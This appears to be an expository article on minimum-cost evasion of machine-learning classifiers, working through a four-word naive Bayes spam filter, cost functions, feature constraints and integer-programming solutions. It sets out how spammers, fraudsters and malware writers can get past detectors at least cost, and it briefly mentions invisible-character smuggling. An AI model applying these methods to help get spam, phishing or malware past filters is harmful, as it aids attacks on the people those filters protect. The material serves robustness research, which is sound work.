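# Minimum-cost evasion of classifiers under feature-modification constraints

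## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Minimum-cost evasion is the problem of finding the least costly change to a malicious input that makes a classifier label it innocent. The standard example is email spam. A spammer can get a message past a filter by adding harmless words, such as "meeting" or "agenda". But these words weaken the sales pitch and cost the spammer sales, so the spammer wants to add only as many as it takes to get through. Fraudsters and malware writers face the same problem.

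Spammers still work this way. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails padded with text meant for the filter and not the reader. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes invisible characters that disguise words before a filter parses them.

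To state the problem in general, write x for the original input and x′ for an altered version. The cost function W(x, x′) gives the price of turning x into x′. The feasible set F(x) holds every version of x that the adversary can actually produce. The adversary's problem is then to

minimise W(x, x′) over all x′ in F(x) that the classifier labels innocent.

The solution is the least-cost evasion of x. The adversary makes this change only if it costs less than the evasion value, which is the difference between what the adversary earns from a delivered message and from a blocked one. Otherwise, the adversary leaves the input unchanged. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the first full treatment of the problem, observes that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

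Cost can include disadvantages to the attacker other than spending money. For example, a malicious PDF file grows as its maker disguises it, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) counts the extra size as a cost because larger files take longer to transmit and so infect fewer machines. The border between cost and feasibility is not sharp, since an impossible change can be treated as one with infinite cost, as *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) does.

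### A four-word spam filter

A classifier works only on features, which are measured properties of an input. For example, a spam filter might use four features, each recording whether an email contains one of the words "free", "meeting", "agenda" and "invoice". To train the filter, its designer takes emails that people have already sorted and counts how often each word appears in the malicious and the innocent ones. The table gives the resulting probabilities and the spammer's cost of adding each word.

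| Word | Probability in malicious mail | Probability in innocent mail | Odds factor if present | Odds factor if absent | Cost of adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | – |
| meeting | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| agenda | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| invoice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |

Half of all mail is malicious. Blocking an innocent email is exactly as bad as delivering a malicious one. The spammer can add words but not remove them. The evasion value is 6.

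The probabilities run from class to word: they give the chance that a malicious email contains "free". The filter needs the reverse, the chance that an email containing "free" is malicious. Bayes's rule makes the conversion, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of malicious divided by the probability of innocent:

odds after reading the email = odds before reading it × P(x | malicious) / P(x | innocent)

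Here P(x | malicious) is the probability that a malicious email has exactly the features x. A naive Bayes classifier computes that probability by assuming that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. The fraction on the right then becomes a product with one factor per word, and these are the odds factors in the table. The assumption is false for real mail, where "agenda" and "meeting" tend to appear together. Naive Bayes was nonetheless the standard spam classifier in 2004, and Dalvi and colleagues chose it because it was simple and efficient and had worked well in practice.

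If a message contains only "free", the odds that it is malicious start at 1, since the classes are equally likely, and the presence of "free" multiplies them by 4. The missing words also change the odds. Nine in ten malicious emails lack "meeting", against five in ten innocent ones, so its absence multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The absence of "agenda" multiplies them by 1.5 and that of "invoice" by 1.6. The odds that the message is malicious are therefore 17.28 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

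Logarithms turn this product into a sum. The log-odds of the message are 1.386 + 0.588 + 0.405 + 0.470, or about 2.85, with one term for each word. The filter blocks the message if this total is above a threshold. An input's gap is the amount by which its total exceeds the threshold.

The threshold, in odds, is the loss from blocking an innocent email instead of delivering it, divided by the loss from delivering a malicious email instead of blocking it. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 1, or 0 in log-odds, so the gap for the "free" message is the full 2.85. In real mail systems, blocking innocent mail is far worse than delivering spam. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues valued a correct decision at 1, a missed spam at −1, and a blocked innocent email at −10, −100 or −1,000. The resulting thresholds are odds of 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5 to 1. At either of the two higher thresholds,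 the filter would deliver the "free" message as it stands, so the spammer would not need to change it.

### Why the cheapest change can be hard to find

Since the log-odds are a sum, adding "meeting" lowers them by the same amount whatever else the email contains. Naive Bayes shares this property with every linear classifier, meaning any classifier that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Against a linear classifier the spammer has a shopping problem. Each word i has a cost wᵢ and a gain gᵢ, the amount by which adding it lowers the log-odds, and the gains must add up to at least the gap. Let dᵢ be 1 if the spammer adds word i and 0 if not. The task is to

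minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ subject to Σ gᵢdᵢ ≥ gap, with every dᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear cost under linear constraints, and fast general methods exist for solving it. This problem would be a linear program if each dᵢ could take any value between 0 and 1, but a word such as "meeting" is either added or not, so each dᵢ must be 0 or 1. Requiring whole numbers makes it an integer linear program. When only some of the variables must be whole numbers, the problem is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

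Requiring whole numbers greatly increases the work involved. If the spammer can add or leave out each of three words, there are eight versions of the message to compare; with thirty words, there are more than a billion. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity, reduces to it. A fast method for every case of the spammer's problem would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, along with many other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

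However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it protects a filter less than it might appear to. If every word costs the same, the spammer can add the words that most strongly indicate a legitimate message, strongest first, until the message passes. An adversary may also accept an evasion that costs more than the minimum, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study evasions that cost at most a fixed multiple of the minimum.

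### What the adversary controls and knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. A new draft (NIST, 2026), released on 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December, concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions rather than only returning answers. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The previous edition uses the same scheme and covers classifiers in detail.

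*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines evasion as an attack on a model already in use, in which the adversary modifies the inputs but not the model. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies training examples. A spammer evades a filter by adding "agenda" to a message, and poisons its training data by inserting spam labeled as innocent, so that the filter learns to treat "free" as harmless. The distinction blurs when a filter retrains on the mail it receives, because earlier evasions then become training data.

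Adversaries also differ in how much they know about the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the adversary has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the adversary has little or none and has at most query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge and might know the type of classifier but not its weights. Dalvi and colleagues assume full knowledge on both sides, so the spammer knows every number in the filter, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and evasion value.

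Lowd and Meek call the assumption of a perfectly informed adversary unrealistic. The spammer they describe opens an email account behind the target filter, sends test messages to it and watches which ones arrive. Their criticism is fair for spammers, but it matters less for someone testing a filter. The minimum evasion cost under full knowledge is a lower bound for any adversary with the same costs and options, because knowing less cannot make a lower-cost evasion possible.

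### Two uses of the answer, and a neighbouring question

A defender can use the least-cost evasion to predict what the adversary will do. If spammers disguise their messages at the lowest possible cost, then an innocent-looking email that could be made from a typical spam message at low cost deserves more suspicion than its words alone would justify. Dalvi and colleagues built their defence on this inference.

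Only evidence from real attacks can show how far the forecast holds. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. Dalvi and colleagues themselves expected that real adversaries would often act suboptimally. A defender who relies on the exact optimum may therefore miss the disguises that real attackers choose.

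The other use of the minimum cost is to measure robustness, which does not require anyone to behave optimally. A classifier with a higher minimum evasion cost is harder to fool. Lowd and Meek call this the minimal adversarial cost and propose using it to compare classifiers. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set both to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the evasions that their search found took a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy model, a linear classifier with differently fitted weights. So two filters with the same rate of false alarms can differ by about a factor of two in evasion cost, although the experiment measured all its costs from a single spam message. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) uses the measure in design, choosing a filter's words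 for both accuracy and the number of changes a spammer would need.

Such measurements can overestimate the minimum cost but not underestimate it. Finding an evasion at cost 10 proves that the minimum is at most 10, but ruling out a lower-cost evasion requires an exact method or a mathematical bound. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of published defences that looked strong against weak attacks but failed against better ones, including thirteen in a single study.

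Much of the later literature instead studies how far an adversary with a fixed budget can push the classifier's score towards innocent. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) argue for this version in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. An input that only just crosses the threshold stops working once the defender moves the threshold slightly. A prudent attacker will therefore use the whole budget to reach the lowest score possible, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' spammer stops at the lowest-cost set of words that gets past the filter. Even in the four-word filter, the two aims lead to different words when the budget is 6, which is more than the spammer needs.

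The two questions are linked because a malicious input withstands every attack within a budget B exactly when its least-cost evasion costs more than B. We can therefore use the minimum cost for each malicious input in a test set to calculate the share that the classifier would still catch at any budget. This share is the classifier's robust accuracy on the malicious inputs. Robust accuracy overall is the proportion of all inputs classified correctly after the adversary's best allowed change. An attack run at one budget gives, at most, the share for that budget.

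### From spam filters to deep learning

Naive Bayes filters did well against spam at first. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers rebuilt the filters by hand each time, and each repair prompted new tricks. Dalvi and colleagues objected that existing methods for data that change over time did not let the change depend on the classifier itself, which is what makes an adversary hard to handle. They modelled the contest as a game between the classifier and the adversary, each with its own costs and gains.

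In the 2004 paper's experiments on Ling-Spam, a collection of messages from a linguistics mailing list, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was lowest. It missed all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes the 2004 paper as the pioneering model of the subject. In 2005, Lowd and Meek replaced the fully informed spammer with one who has to experiment to learn about the filter.

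Both papers dealt with classifiers simple enough to analyse word by word. In 2013 two groups independently found a method for more complicated ones. When a classifier's score varies smoothly with its input, an adversary can use calculus to find the direction in which a small change lowers the score fastest, and follow it step by step. Biggio and colleagues used this method to help malicious PDF files evade detection by support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks that classify images. They looked for the smallest change to an image that altered its label, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the changed images.

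Research on evasion then grew quickly. Much of it was on images, where an attacker can shift any pixel by a tiny amount and cost is usually a distance between the original and altered images. Attackers have less freedom with emails, network traffic and program files. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which attacks designed for continuous data, applied directly, produced inputs that could not exist.

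## What a change costs and which changes are possible

The minimum-cost evasion depends on the classifier, the cost function W(x, x′) and the feasible set F(x). The analyst has to choose the last two. If the cost function is wrong, or if the feasible set contains inputs that nobody could produce, even an exact computation gives the wrong minimum.

### Ways to measure cost

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, model the operator of automated Twitter accounts, who buys older accounts and extra likes to get past a bot detector. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the choice of cost function matters. The detector's suspicion score falls by 4 points for each month of account age and by 3 points for each hundred likes, and an account must lose 84 points to pass. Here sᵢ is the size of the change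 in feature i, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, counted in months for age and hundreds for likes.

| Cost function | Formula | Least-cost change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | number of i with sᵢ > 0 | at least 21 months, or at least 2,800 likes | 1 |
| Sum of changes | Σ sᵢ | 21 months | 21 |
| Weighted sum, at $2 a month and $1 per hundred likes | Σ wᵢsᵢ | 2,800 likes | $28 |
| Euclidean distance | √(Σ sᵢ²) | 13.4 months and 1,008 likes | 16.8 |
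| Maximum change | max sᵢ | 12 months and 1,200 likes | 12 |

If cost is the plain or weighted sum of the feature changes, the minimum-cost evasion puts the whole change into whichever feature lowers the score most per unit of cost. If cost is the largest single change, the minimum-cost evasion uses every feature, because once the operator has changed one feature by 12, changing the others by the same amount adds no cost. If cost is the number of features changed, the size of each change doesn't matter, so adding 2,800 likes costs the same as adding one.

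Papers usually call the unweighted measures ℓ₀ (number), ℓ₁ (sum), ℓ₂ (Euclidean) and ℓ∞ (maximum), or Lp norms as a family. They suit images, where every feature is a pixel's brightness on the same scale. In a table, the result depends on the units. If we count likes in tens instead of hundreds, the Euclidean solution shifts from 13.4 months and 1,008 likes to 20.9 months and 16 likes. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing classifiers of tabular data, therefore rescales the features first. Its cost combines the largest rescaled change with the number of features changed, to prevent attacks from changing a few features enormously or all of them slightly.

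For features that are only present or absent, such as words, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the number of words changed, and the largest change to any one feature is 1 however many words the spammer adds. Giving each word its own cost can distinguish between changes that these measures treat as equal. In the four-word filter, the spammer must add at least two of the three innocent words to get the "free" message through. If every word costs the same, the three pairs tie. With the costs in the filter's table, "agenda" and "invoice" together cost 4, while either pair that includes "meeting" costs 5.

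Costs can also depend on direction. Kireev and colleagues give each numeric feature one price aᵢ for raising it and another, bᵢ, for lowering it:

Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) = aᵢ · max(x′ᵢ − xᵢ, 0) + bᵢ · max(xᵢ − x′ᵢ, 0).

The four-word filter is an extreme case, because adding "agenda" costs 2, while removing "free" is impossible and so has infinite cost. Gallé (2018), in *What Can I Do Now?*, uses the same mathematics for a benign purpose, to tell people rejected by an algorithm what they could change to get a different answer. Each person sets the costs. Getting younger has an infinite cost, and the cost of losing weight might grow with the square of the amount lost.

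The case for measuring cost in money is strongest for fraud. Kireev and colleagues point out that early work on evasion used costs, but that researchers largely switched to distances after the discovery of adversarial images, where the aim was a change too small to see. That aim is hard to apply to a payment. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a "small" change, and raising a transaction from $200 to $2,000 is very visible but also far more profitable. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the gain g vary from one input to another. The adversary goes ahead if g minus the cost is at least some margin τ, so each input has its own budget of g − τ. The four-word filter, with its single evasion value of 6, is the special case in which every message is worth the same and the margin is zero.

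A defender rarely knows the adversary's costs, but Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound on them is enough for a guarantee, because a system that withstands an adversary with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

In the Ling-Spam experiment where the ordinary filter missed every spam email, each added word cost 1 and the evasion value was 20. Dalvi and colleagues also tried two other cost models on the same messages. When each added character cost 0.1, the filter missed 477 of the 481 spam emails. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, at a cost of 1 per replacement, the filter missed 408, although it also represented the text differently in that test. The ordinary filter therefore failed badly under all three cost models, but it caught 73 emails when the spammer was limited to synonyms.

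### When costs do not add up

Dalvi and colleagues assume that costs are additive, meaning that the price of changing an input is the sum of the prices of changing its features. They also assume that each feature's cost is what they call a semi-metric. Leaving a feature alone costs nothing, any real change costs something, and a direct change never costs more than a detour through an intermediate value:

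W(x, x″) ≤ W(x, x′) + W(x′, x″).

This is the triangle inequality. They argue that it holds in most real domains because the adversary can always make a change through intermediate steps. That is right if W gives the lowest cost of making a change by any route. The inequality can fail if W only lists the costs of direct edits, but replacing each cost with that of the cheapest route fixes this. Symmetry is not assumed, so adding a word may cost less than removing it.

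Together, the two assumptions imply that if the adversary has already made part of a least-cost change, the least-cost way to finish is to make the rest of it. Suppose the least-cost evasion of a message is to add "agenda" and "invoice". Then for a message that already contains "agenda", and is otherwise the same, the least-cost evasion is to add "invoice". If another way to finish cost less, the spammer could have added "agenda" to the original message and then finished that way, at a total cost below the supposed minimum. A defender who wants to know which spam messages could have been changed into an innocent-looking email can therefore start by undoing one change at a time.

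The theorem no longer holds if making changes together costs less than making them separately. Suppose the spammer can paste in a stock sentence containing both "meeting" and "agenda" at a cost of 3, while adding the two words separately would cost 5. The stock sentence is now the least-cost evasion of the "free" message. But if a message already contains "free" and "agenda", its least-cost evasion is to add "invoice" for 2, not "meeting" for 3. These costs satisfy the triangle inequality, but they are not additive, because adding "agenda" and then "meeting" costs 2 + 3 = 5, while adding both together costs only 3.

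The problem is worse if changes come only in bundles. If the spammer could add "agenda" only by adding the whole stock sentence, the word would have no separate cost. An analyst can treat each bundle as a single change with its own cost and gain, and add a constraint so that no word counts twice. This works for a handful of bundles, but when many features can combine freely, there are soon too many possible bundles to handle, which helps explain why additive costs are so common. Kireev and colleagues define cost in a way that allows changes made together to cost less than the same changes made separately, but they too assume additivity when they search for evasions.

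A free change also violates the semi-metric assumption, which requires every real change to have a positive cost. Adding invisible characters to an email is nearly free. If changes are completely free, many disguised versions of a message can tie for the minimum cost, and a defender cannot tell from costs alone which one the spammer will send.

### Three kinds of constraint

The feasible set contains every change the adversary can make, regardless of cost. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that propose attacks on classifiers of tabular data and distinguishes three kinds of constraint.

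Mutability constraints specify which features an adversary cannot change, such as a date of birth or a blood group. In the four-word filter, for example, the spammer cannot remove "free".

Structural constraints restrict each feature to values that make sense for it. An age, for example, must be a whole number between 0 and perhaps 120. Most classifiers accept only numbers, so a common way to represent a category is to give each possible value its own column. The type of payment device then becomes one column for Android, one for iPhone and one for desktop. Exactly one of the three must be 1 and the others 0, so a row with 0.5 in two columns, or with 1 in all three, is invalid.

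Relational constraints limit which feature values can occur together. A borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts, and total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts. Ben-Tov and colleagues give an example from phishing detection, where an attack produced feature values for a web page with 100 per cent empty links and 20 per cent links to other sites. No page can have both values, although each is possible by itself.

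Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 33 of the 53 studies considered mutability, 38 considered structure and 28 considered relations, but only 13 considered all three. A study that leaves one out is not necessarily wrong, since some datasets have no relations worth enforcing. But 34 of the studies used Lp norms as an attack objective, and a small norm does not guarantee that a change respects any of the three. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters only one feature, but the application then describes a different applicant.

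Enforcing feature constraints can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested several attacks on a network-traffic classifier that was 99.7 per cent accurate on ordinary data. One was HopSkipJump, which was designed for images. Without constraints, it put values as high as 247,739 in the columns for connection state, where only 0 and 1 are valid. The classifier labelled all 737 of the altered samples as harmless. When Silva and colleagues rounded the attack's output to valid values, its success rate fell to 48.3 per cent.

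Silva and colleagues also scored the unconstrained attack with a penalty for implausible inputs, which reduced its success rate from 100 to 0.14 per cent. The lower figure comes from a formula that discounts distant inputs, so it is not the share of valid evasions. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, kept to the constraints and succeeded in 84.5 per cent of cases. A tester who had used only the image attacks and discounted their invalid results would have wrongly rated this classifier as robust. The test covered only types, ranges and categories, and they leave relations between features to future work.

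### Writing constraints by hand or mining them from data

A domain expert can write down the constraints. Of the 19 studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review that enforced relations explicitly, 14 took them from expert knowledge. These rules are easy to check, but they have to be written again for each new dataset, and an expert may overlook a rule that seems too obvious to mention.

The alternative is to mine constraints by having a program search a dataset for rules that its rows obey. Ben-Tov and colleagues mine denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that can never hold together. One such constraint could forbid open accounts from exceeding total accounts. A denial constraint can also compare two rows, for example by ruling out two customers with the same postcode in different cities. Some mining methods accept a rule only if every row obeys it, so a single typing error in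 the data can eliminate a true rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead tolerate a small share of violations, which protects against such errors but risks accepting a rule that is false for a few rare, genuine cases.

Mistakes in the constraints shift the minimum cost in a predictable direction. A false constraint removes real options from the feasible set, so the computed minimum can only rise or stay the same, and the classifier may look safer than it is. The classifier may look weaker than it is when a constraint is missing, because admitting impossible inputs can only lower the computed minimum or leave it unchanged. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both errors, calling a set of constraints complete to the extent that genuine inputs satisfy it and sound to the extent that impossible inputs violate it.

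Suppose that no message in a small sample of mail contains both "free" and "invoice". A mining program might then output the rule that the two words never occur together. That rule excludes the spammer's best evasion, "agenda" and "invoice" at a cost of 4, and raises the computed minimum to 5, although a real spammer could still write the excluded message. Mining has this weakness in general because the data show which combinations people have produced so far, while the feasible set should contain everything an adversary could produce if doing so were worthwhile.

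A related approach trains a generative model to produce inputs that resemble the data, without explicit rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 13 studies that enforce relations between features only implicitly, most commonly with such models. They also cite a finding that up to 99 per cent of samples from generative models violated known constraints.

Constraints limit the adversary, but researchers disagree about how much. Sheatsley and colleagues found that attacks obeying mined constraints succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, and concluded that constraints make classifiers more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same mining method with an attack designed for tabular data, which succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time, so much of the apparent protection had come from the weakness of the earlier attack.

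### From feature vectors back to real objects

A feature vector that satisfies every known constraint may still correspond to no real object. An adversary edits an email or a program, and the classifier receives only the features computed from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector φ(z).

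This mapping usually has no inverse. In the four-word filter, many emails share one vector, since the filter ignores word order and every word outside its list. If the filter also recorded message length, some vectors would match no possible email, such as one with "free" and "meeting" both present and a length of one word. So the adversary cannot simply compute the ideal vector and convert it into a message. It has to find edits to a real message that bring its features close to that vector.

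Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for these edits, all of which also apply to spam. The edits must be ones the adversary can make, and some adversaries may be able to add text but not remove it. They must preserve the object's function, so the email still has to sell the product. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the edits must survive any processing before classification, such as a step that strips hidden text from a message. The second and third conditions are difficult to verify. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat programs as equivalent if they pass an agreed set of tests. Plausibility often has to be judged by a person.

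Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement that an evasion preserve the input's true class. They count any feasible change that achieves the adversary's goal within its budget as a threat. The disagreement matters little for fraud and spam, because an edit that stops the fraud or spam from working also removes the adversary's gain. It matters more for loans, because an applicant who pays off a debt to satisfy a credit model may have become a better risk, and the lender would then have no reason to count that as an attack.

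A real edit also tends to change more features than the adversary intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra ones side-effect features. If the adversary aims for a change δ in the vector x, the edited object has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where η is the side effect. A spammer who wants to add "agenda" has to write a sentence around it if the message is to look natural, and a larger filter will count the other words of that sentence too. They may help or hurt, and in domains such as software the adversary generally cannot calculate the effect in advance.

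Side effects are a particular problem for least-cost evasions, which barely cross the threshold. Adding "agenda" and "invoice" lowers the log-odds of the "free" message by 3.18, only 0.33 more than the 2.85 needed to reach the threshold. If the changes also introduced a single word that multiplies the odds by 1.4, the filter would block the message. A cautious spammer therefore has another reason to choose an evasion that costs more than the minimum.

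Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when an attack on real objects exists. Such an attack requires a change to the feature vector that evades the classifier and satisfies the feature constraints. The existence of such a change is also sufficient if the adversary can turn every permitted change to the vector into a valid edit of the object that produces exactly those features. This condition nearly holds for images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for software. If the constraints allow every change that is really possible and the feature costs do not exceed the real ones, the necessary condition implies that the minimum cost computed on vectors is a lower bound on the cost of evading with a real object, which may be much higher.

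### How real adversaries behave

In the model, the spammer knows the cost of every change and picks the lowest-cost set that evades the classifier. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that attackers use the mathematical methods in the research literature, most of which follow the gradient, the direction of fastest change in the classifier's score. They found no incident stemming from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. They also studied phishing pages in which attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images. Most of the pages that the detector could not classify with confidence were unlike anything in its training data.

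A 2021 competition suggests why attackers might ignore the optimum. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. The winning attack may well have taken longer to develop, and researchers seldom count that time. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that included human effort.

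One way to add effort to the model is to spread it over the messages that benefit. If finding a change takes work worth S, and the spammer uses the change in n messages, each message costs

W(x, x′) + S/n.

A spammer who guesses "meeting" and "agenda" has a cost of 5 per message, and one who finds "agenda" and "invoice" has a cost of 4. If the search for the better pair costs 1,000, it is worthwhile only for someone who sends more than 1,000 messages. On this reasoning, we should expect spammers with a single target to guess and mass mailers to optimise carefully, provided that the filter they face stays the same long enough for the savings to cover the cost of the search.

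Some evidence suggests that attackers do not optimise, but Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove it. They drew their phishing sample from pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any page it confidently accepted, which is what a good optimiser would aim for. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses 100 of the pages, adds that two researchers inferred the attackers' strategies from the results, and that only the attackers could confirm them. Lists of known attacks are not much help either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published cases of supposedly real attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them, without malice.

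Newer work has not overturned the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detectors, still reports no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients, and describes simple blind changes as the most practical attack. However, an attacker can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary might make random changes and keep the best ones, which would differ from the gradient method only in how it picks candidates. With enough attempts, such an attacker could get close to the minimum cost.

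Real systems also contain more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and a spammer has to get past every layer. The minimum cost of evading one model in the series is therefore only part of the cost of evading the system.

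Leaving out labour and extra layers does little harm when measuring robustness. Both add to the adversary's cost, so a minimum that ignores them is still a valid lower bound. The bound fails if the feasible set omits an option the adversary has, such as putting the whole sales pitch into a picture, where a word filter finds no words to count.

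## Exact solutions for naive Bayes and linear classifiers

A naive Bayes filter adds up one contribution per feature, and the spammer's costs also add up feature by feature, so Dalvi and colleagues could write the search for the least-cost evasion as an integer linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. They call the solution the minimum-cost camouflage, or MCC. The spammer in their model assumes that the filter's designer has not prepared for altered messages.

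### The integer program

In the four-word filter, each feature can change in only one way, because a word is either present or absent. Other features offer a choice. If a feature records which word stands at a certain place in the message, the spammer might replace "free" with "complimentary" or with "gratis". The program therefore has a variable δᵢᵥ for each feature i and each new value v, equal to 1 if the spammer changes feature i to v and 0 if not. Each change has a cost, Wᵢ(xᵢ, v), and a gain, the amount by which it lowers the log-odds:

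gᵢᵥ = LO(xᵢ) − LO(v), where LO(v) = ln [P(v | malicious) / P(v | innocent)].

The spammer's task is to

minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ gᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap,

Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every feature i, and every δᵢᵥ equal to 0 or 1.

The first constraint ensures that the filter delivers the message. The second allows each feature at most one new value. Without it, the program could count the gains from putting both "complimentary" and "gratis" in the same place. If every feature is a word that the spammer can only add, the second constraint holds automatically and the program reduces to the shopping problem described earlier.

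The same program works for any linear classifier. If the classifier computes a score Σ aᵢxᵢ and blocks inputs that score above a threshold T, the gap is Σ aᵢxᵢ − T, and changing feature i to v reduces the gap by aᵢ(xᵢ − v). Lowd and Meek point out that this family includes naive Bayes, linear support vector machines and maximum entropy models. The program also works when the score is a sum of nonlinear functions of individual features, as in a credit scorecard that awards separate points for each age band.

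### The least-cost evasion of the "free" message

The message that contains only "free" has odds of 17.28 to 1, and the filter delivers it once the odds are 1 or lower. Adding "meeting" replaces a factor of 1.8 with one of 0.2, which divides the odds by 9. Adding "agenda" divides them by 6, and adding "invoice" divides them by 4. In log-odds, the three words give reductions of 2.20, 1.79 and 1.39, and delivery requires a total reduction of at least 2.85. The table lists all eight versions of the message.

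| Words added | Cost | Odds of malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 17.28 | blocked |
| agenda | 2 | 2.88 | blocked |
| invoice | 2 | 4.32 | blocked |
| meeting | 3 | 1.92 | blocked |
| agenda, invoice | 4 | 0.72 | delivered |
| meeting, agenda | 5 | 0.32 | delivered |
| meeting, invoice | 5 | 0.48 | delivered |
| all three | 7 | 0.08 | delivered |

The least-cost evasion adds "agenda" and "invoice" at a total cost of 4. Since the evasion value is 6, the spammer makes the change, for a net gain of 2.

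Two obvious greedy methods miss this solution. A spammer who always adds the word with the largest gain starts with "meeting", which leaves a gap of 0.65, and then adds "agenda", for a total cost of 5. A spammer who chooses by gain per unit of cost adds "agenda" (0.90) and then "meeting" (0.73), which ranks just ahead of "invoice" (0.69), again for a total cost of 5. In both cases, the spammer incurs extra cost by lowering the log-odds more than is needed to evade the filter.

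Choosing words by gain per unit of cost would be optimal if the spammer could add a fraction of a word for the same fraction of its cost and gain. Adding all of "agenda" would cost 2 and leave 1.06 of the gap, and adding 48 per cent of "meeting" would close the rest for 1.44, a total of 3.44. Real emails can only include whole words, but every whole-word evasion is also a permitted solution of the fractional problem, so none can cost less than 3.44. Since the word costs are whole numbers, the true minimum is at least 4, and "agenda" with "invoice" achieves it. General-purpose solvers apply the same kind of bound to larger problems. They divide the possible solutions into groups, compute a fractional lower bound for each group, and discard any group whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

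### Why this is a knapsack problem

If the spammer starts with all three words in the message, choosing which to remove is a knapsack problem. Together the words lower the log-odds by 5.38, which is 2.53 more than necessary, so the removed words can have a total gain of at most 2.53. This limit is the knapsack's capacity. Each word's weight is its gain, and its value is the cost saved by removing it. "Meeting" has a weight of 2.20 and a value of 3, so it fits. "Agenda" and "invoice" have a combined value of 4, but their combined weight of 3.18 exceeds the capacity. The best choice is to remove "meeting", which leaves the pair in the table.

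The proof of NP-hardness uses the same translation in the other direction. Each item in a given knapsack problem becomes a word, with the item's weight as the word's gain and its value as the word's cost. The gap is the total weight minus the capacity. The words left out of the least-cost evasion then correspond to the best items to pack, so the evasion problem is at least as hard as knapsack.

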